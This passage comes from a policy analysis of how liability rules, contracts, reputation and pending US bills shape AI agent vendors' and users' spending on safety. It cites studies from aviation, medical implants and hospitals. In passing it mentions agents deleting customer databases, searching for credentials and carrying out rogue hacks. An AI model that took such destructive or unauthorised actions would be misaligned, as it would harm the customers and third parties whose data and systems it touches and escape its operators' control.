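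The evidence from current products is mixed. Anysphere's clause on automatic execution fits the prediction well because it puts all the risks on customers who enable it. Anthropic's auto mode removes interruptions, as predicted, but Anthropic also paid for a second model to review commands. Its contracts already protected it from most of the losses, so something other than legal liability was influencing the company.

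Under the blame-the-design position, a vendor can reduce what it expects to pay by making the agent do less. The agent might refuse to touch anything that looks like a production system, or ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests. The vendor also raises its prices. In the example, a vendor that bears every loss needs another $520 a year from each customer, which adds about a fifth to a $2,400 subscription.

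Customers would not share that increase fairly. With only the safeguard, a freelancer with $1,000 of data at stake has an expected loss of $5 a year, while a company with $1 million at stake has one of $5,000. If the vendor charges both the same price, the freelancer subsidises the company and may stop buying. George Priest made this criticism of US product liability in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987). Vendors can charge more for access to live systems, but they would need to know what those systems are worth.

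Liability could also change who builds agents. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A model developer that has to pay for accidents in other companies' products has a reason to build those products itself, so that it controls the tools and the approval prompts. That might make agents safer but leave buyers with fewer vendors.

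Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability partly because risky activities can benefit people who never pay the company for them. If an agent helps a small charity build its booking system, the people who use the system gain, but the vendor collects only the subscription. A vendor that must pay for all the harm its product does but receives only part of the benefit may offer too little of the product. Under negligence law, courts can consider the wider benefits when they decide what was reasonable. The objection is stronger for general-purpose models than for the narrow issue of deletions, since adding a snapshot before a deletion takes away almost none of the benefit.

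Yao argues that if courts have no method for dividing fault, either victims will go uncompensated or developers will face liability so uncertain that it discourages innovation or leads them to choose lenient jurisdictions. A vendor's estimate of its liability also depends on how juries assign blame. If jurors tend to shift the agent's share of blame to the nearest human, as Nguyen and colleagues found that some do, vendors will expect to pay less in damages than the quality of their safeguards would justify. However, the paper also cites research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

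### Evidence from aircraft, manufacturers and hospitals

Nobody has measured how liability changes the safety of AI agents. Studies of other industries test the predictions separately, but those industries differ from the AI agent industry in important ways.

The best evidence that product liability can make users careless comes from small aircraft. The US General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 stopped most people from suing the manufacturer over a small plane more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared accidents in planes that passed the age limit with accidents in newer planes, before and after the Act. Once manufacturers were no longer liable, the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent. Owners retired old planes, and pilots flew less at night, filed more flight plans and wore seat belts more often.

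This result is striking because pilots already have a strong reason to fly safely. If the prospect of a lawsuit affected how people flew their own planes, the prospect of compensation could well affect how a company stores its tokens. Pilots are also trained and have a lot of control over the risk, so they resemble expert developers more than most consumers do.

But the study measures only one side of the model. The planes were at least 18 years old, so their manufacturers could do little to improve them, and the Act could hardly make their designs worse. An agent vendor can change its product every week. If it were relieved of liability, the safety lost through fewer design improvements might far exceed the safety gained from more careful users. The Act also kept manufacturers liable to people who were not on board, such as someone in a house that the plane hit. The same distinction would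 be sensible for people harmed by an agent they never used.

Aviation also offers some support for the prediction about higher prices and withdrawn products. Cessna stopped making single-engine piston planes in 1986, blaming liability costs, and resumed production after the Act passed. Demand had collapsed in those years, so liability was probably not the only cause.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) uses insurance data on US manufacturers in the 1980s to compare liability costs with research spending as a share of sales. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research, and at the average level liability raised research spending by about 15 percent. At very high levels the effect was negative. The increase was mostly in research on products rather than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies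 were trying to avoid design claims.

That pattern suggests that moderate liability encourages vendors to improve their designs, while extreme liability drives them away from risky products. The study measured spending, not accidents, so it does not show that the research made anything safer. It also does not show whether AI companies' liability is low, moderate or extreme. Vendors of coding agents probably face low liability for deleted business data because of their contractual caps and the economic loss rule. Chatbot companies facing wrongful-death lawsuits may have much higher liability.

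*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes a case in which liability clearly harmed innovation. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed in many patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, although it had earned very little from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly.

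An agent vendor that builds on a licensed model is in much the same position as Vitek, and the model developer is in DuPont's. If courts let injured customers pursue the developer whenever a small vendor fails, the developer might stop supplying small vendors. But implants were a negligible part of DuPont's business, so leaving cost it almost nothing, whereas a model developer earns much of its revenue from companies that build agents. It therefore seems more likely to tighten the conditions on how vendors may use the model than to withdraw completely. A model developer can also train its model to be less destructive, whereas DuPont had no practical way to make Vitek's implant safer.

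Evidence from hospitals supports holding providers liable. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five US states that capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases in the mid-2000s. Rates of preventable complications gradually rose afterwards, compared with states that had not introduced caps. Hospital patients can do little to protect themselves, so reducing liability made providers less careful without making anyone else more careful.

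The aviation and hospital studies fit the model. Removing liability reduced accidents where users controlled the risk and the product could no longer change, but increased harm where the provider controlled the risk. With agents, both parties control some of the risk, because the user controls the credentials and backups and the vendor controls a product that it keeps changing. A rule that gives either party no reason to be careful therefore loses precautions that party could easily take.

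### Reputation

Vendors can lose customers over an accident even if no court makes them pay. Replit and Railway both added safeguards after accidents on their platforms without a court order. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that market pressure and regulation often provide most of the incentive to make widely sold products safe, and that product liability may not justify its legal costs. They put those costs at about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

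Fear of a scandal can steer companies' research toward safety. In late 2009, news reports revealed that CT scanners had given hospital patients excessive doses of radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo found that companies then patented more technology for reducing radiation and brought more new products to market.

In the worked example, if users already take care, the $20 safeguard pays for itself by protecting the vendor's reputation once each accident costs the vendor about $2,860 in lost profit. Losing a few $2,400 subscriptions could be enough. A $500 safeguard would also be worth having, since it would prevent $700 of expected loss, but reputation would justify it only if each accident cost the vendor more than $71,000 in profit. Vendors concerned about their reputation are therefore more likely to add cheap safeguards than expensive ones.

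Reputational pressure also depends on people hearing about the accident and blaming the right company. If a business restores a backup and tells nobody, the vendor's reputation doesn't suffer. A vendor can protect its sales without improving its product by persuading the public that the user was careless, as Amazon may have done when it explained the Kiro incident. After an agent deleted PocketOS's data, readers could blame Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or Crane. Reputation does little for the clinic patient, because the clinic chooses the agent and may never learn that the agent deleted her record.

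### Vendors too small to pay

Liability has little effect on a company with no assets to lose. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. The problem is serious for AI agents because one bad update can harm many customers on the same day.

Suppose an update deletes data at 100 companies, causing $10 million of losses, and the vendor has only $1 million. The vendor can pay only a tenth of the losses, so it treats each $100,000 loss as $10,000. If accidents always hit 100 companies at once and users took care, the safeguard would save the vendor $70 per user a year. The vendor would still buy the safeguard at $20 but not at $100, although society would gain from it at any cost below $700.

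Compulsory insurance is one answer, if insurers set conditions or charge careful vendors less. Another is to make a richer company liable for the loss, as the joint-liability proposal from Nguyen and colleagues would do in some cases. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published a model state bill that would treat developers of the most capable models as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. The bill would also authorise joint and several liability among the companies in the model's supply chain.

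This would give a large developer a reason to check what small vendors do with its models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers and vendors can agree in their contracts how to share the risk. The developer could therefore charge a vendor less for keeping approvals on by default. What happened with Vitek and DuPont could happen again, but the danger would be smaller if the developer paid only for failures that better training could have prevented.

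### Open-weight models

Some AI developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. A programmer who uses such a model with free software may have paid no one and signed no contract, and the people who wrote the software may have no money.

When a user assembles an agent from free parts, the user should probably bear the loss in ordinary cases. That user has chosen the agent's tools, permissions and prompts, and so does the vendor's job as well as the user's. In the model, one party then pays both x and y and bears L, which gives that party the right incentive to prevent its own losses. The incentive fails when a third party suffers the harm and the user cannot pay.

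The original developer can't recall released weights or force anyone to install a safer version, but it can decide what to train, what to test and whether to publish. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version. The bill would exempt end users, deployers and infrastructure providers from this liability but leave existing negligence law in place.

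That bill would not have helped PocketOS, because a deleted database is not a catastrophe. For the harms it does cover, it gives developers an unusually strong reason not to publish a model, because they would have to pay for harm caused by strangers whom they cannot monitor or charge. Kahn lists the possible loss of open-source AI as a drawback of strict liability. Supporters could reply that developers can do nothing after release, so the law should concentrate the incentive just before it.

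Liability rules for commercial vendors can also move users toward open-weight models. If liability adds $520 to the price of a supported agent, some customers will switch to a free one that may have fewer safeguards and no vendor to compensate them. This is a reason to limit the cost of liability by denying compensation for losses that careful users would have avoided.

### The AI LEAD Act

US officials disagree about whether the law needs to change. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that it may not be strong enough, and that few precedents establish who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer must be. This uncertainty weakens vendors'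 incentive to spend on safety. A vendor that sees a one in ten chance of having to pay will treat a $100,000 loss as a $10,000 one, just as the nearly insolvent vendor does.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove some of that uncertainty by treating AI systems as products under federal law. As introduced, it would let claimants sue developers over unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and defective products. Its definition of harm includes financial injury as well as physical injury and property damage, so developers would lose much of the protection the economic loss rule gives them.

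The bill's limit on contracts may be its most important provision for vendors' incentives. Developers could not enforce terms that waive a deployer's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. In the worked example, a $2,400 liability cap led the vendor to omit a $20 safeguard. If a court found such a cap unreasonable, the vendor would again have a reason to add the safeguard. Much would depend on how courts interpret "unreasonably", because a vendor would argue that two businesses can sensibly agree on a cap.

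The bill also leaves some responsibility with the user. A deployer becomes liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and causes harm by doing so. That would deter a company from rewriting the harness to remove approvals. It does less to encourage ordinary care, since leaving a token in the wrong file is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. Rules on comparative fault would have to give users the incentive to avoid that mistake. A company's right to sue under the bill for its own lost data is also less clear than an injured individual's right to sue.

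Like the RISE Act, the AI LEAD Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### The SAFE AI Act draft and harm to third parties

The SAFE AI Act focuses on people who are neither the vendor nor the user. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Vendors' existing incentives to protect these people are the weakest, because people like the clinic patient have no say in the agent's price or design.

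Whether the draft would produce the best result depends on whether careless users would still bear liability. Suppose the $100,000 loss in the example falls on a third party. If the developer pays for the whole loss and the third party cannot sue the user, the user has no reason to spend $300 on care, and the total is $520. If a careless user must repay the developer for the loss, the user and the developer both take care, and the total is $420. Congress could get the lower total by giving developers a right of contribution against careless users, while still letting the third party collect the full loss from the developer.

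Placing the duty on the model's developer raises a further difficulty when a different company sells the agent. Liability for Anthropic would improve Cursor's harness only if Anthropic used its contract with Cursor to demand changes. But it would give Anthropic a direct reason to reduce the model's tendency to search for credentials, which neither users nor courts can easily check.

The word "unintended" also needs a careful definition. If a user tells an agent to damage a competitor's server, the user intended the action and should be responsible for it. In less clear cases, vendors and users will argue about what a vague instruction authorised, and users would have an incentive to keep their instructions vague unless vagueness counted as carelessness.

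The draft combines this liability with direct regulation. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), adds that companies would pay civil penalties for violations and that states could adopt stronger protections. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argues that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, while regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit.

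Both conditions for regulation can apply to agents, but vendors know far more than regulators about how their products fail. Because liability can discourage developers from looking for risks, Ramakrishnan would also give government bodies or neutral experts the power to check that developers look for them. An evaluator inside the company would weaken the incentive to remain ignorant, because the company could no longer count on dangers staying undiscovered. Such oversight looks excessive for the deletion of one customer's database, where ordinary liability with a higher cap would probably do more to increase spending on safety.

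*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a proposal to spread liability more widely. The bill, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' argument that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The model partly supports this argument. If vendor and user each expect to pay the full loss, both take care, whether or not a court would divide the fault correctly. But together they could pay twice what the accident cost, and criminal penalties might deter companies from uses that are worth the risk.

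| Proposal | Who would pay | Likely effect on vendors | Likely effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly the developer | Weakens liability caps, so cheap safeguards become worthwhile | Deters removal of safeguards; does little for ordinary care |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer, for unintended harm to third parties | Rewards more reliable models | Depends on whether careless users must contribute |
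| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators, for hacking | Strong incentive, with a risk of withdrawal | Strong incentive to supervise and restrict agents |

The SAFE AI Act is the furthest from becoming law. Its sponsors released it as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends a month later, so they will almost certainly have to introduce the bill in the next one. Hashim and colleagues call it the only bipartisan bill among the three main proposals on advanced AI, but it has only one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. President Trump has also rejected new AI safeguards. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Vendors will therefore consider their contracts, insurers and reputations, rather than this bill, when they decide what to spend on safety in 2027.
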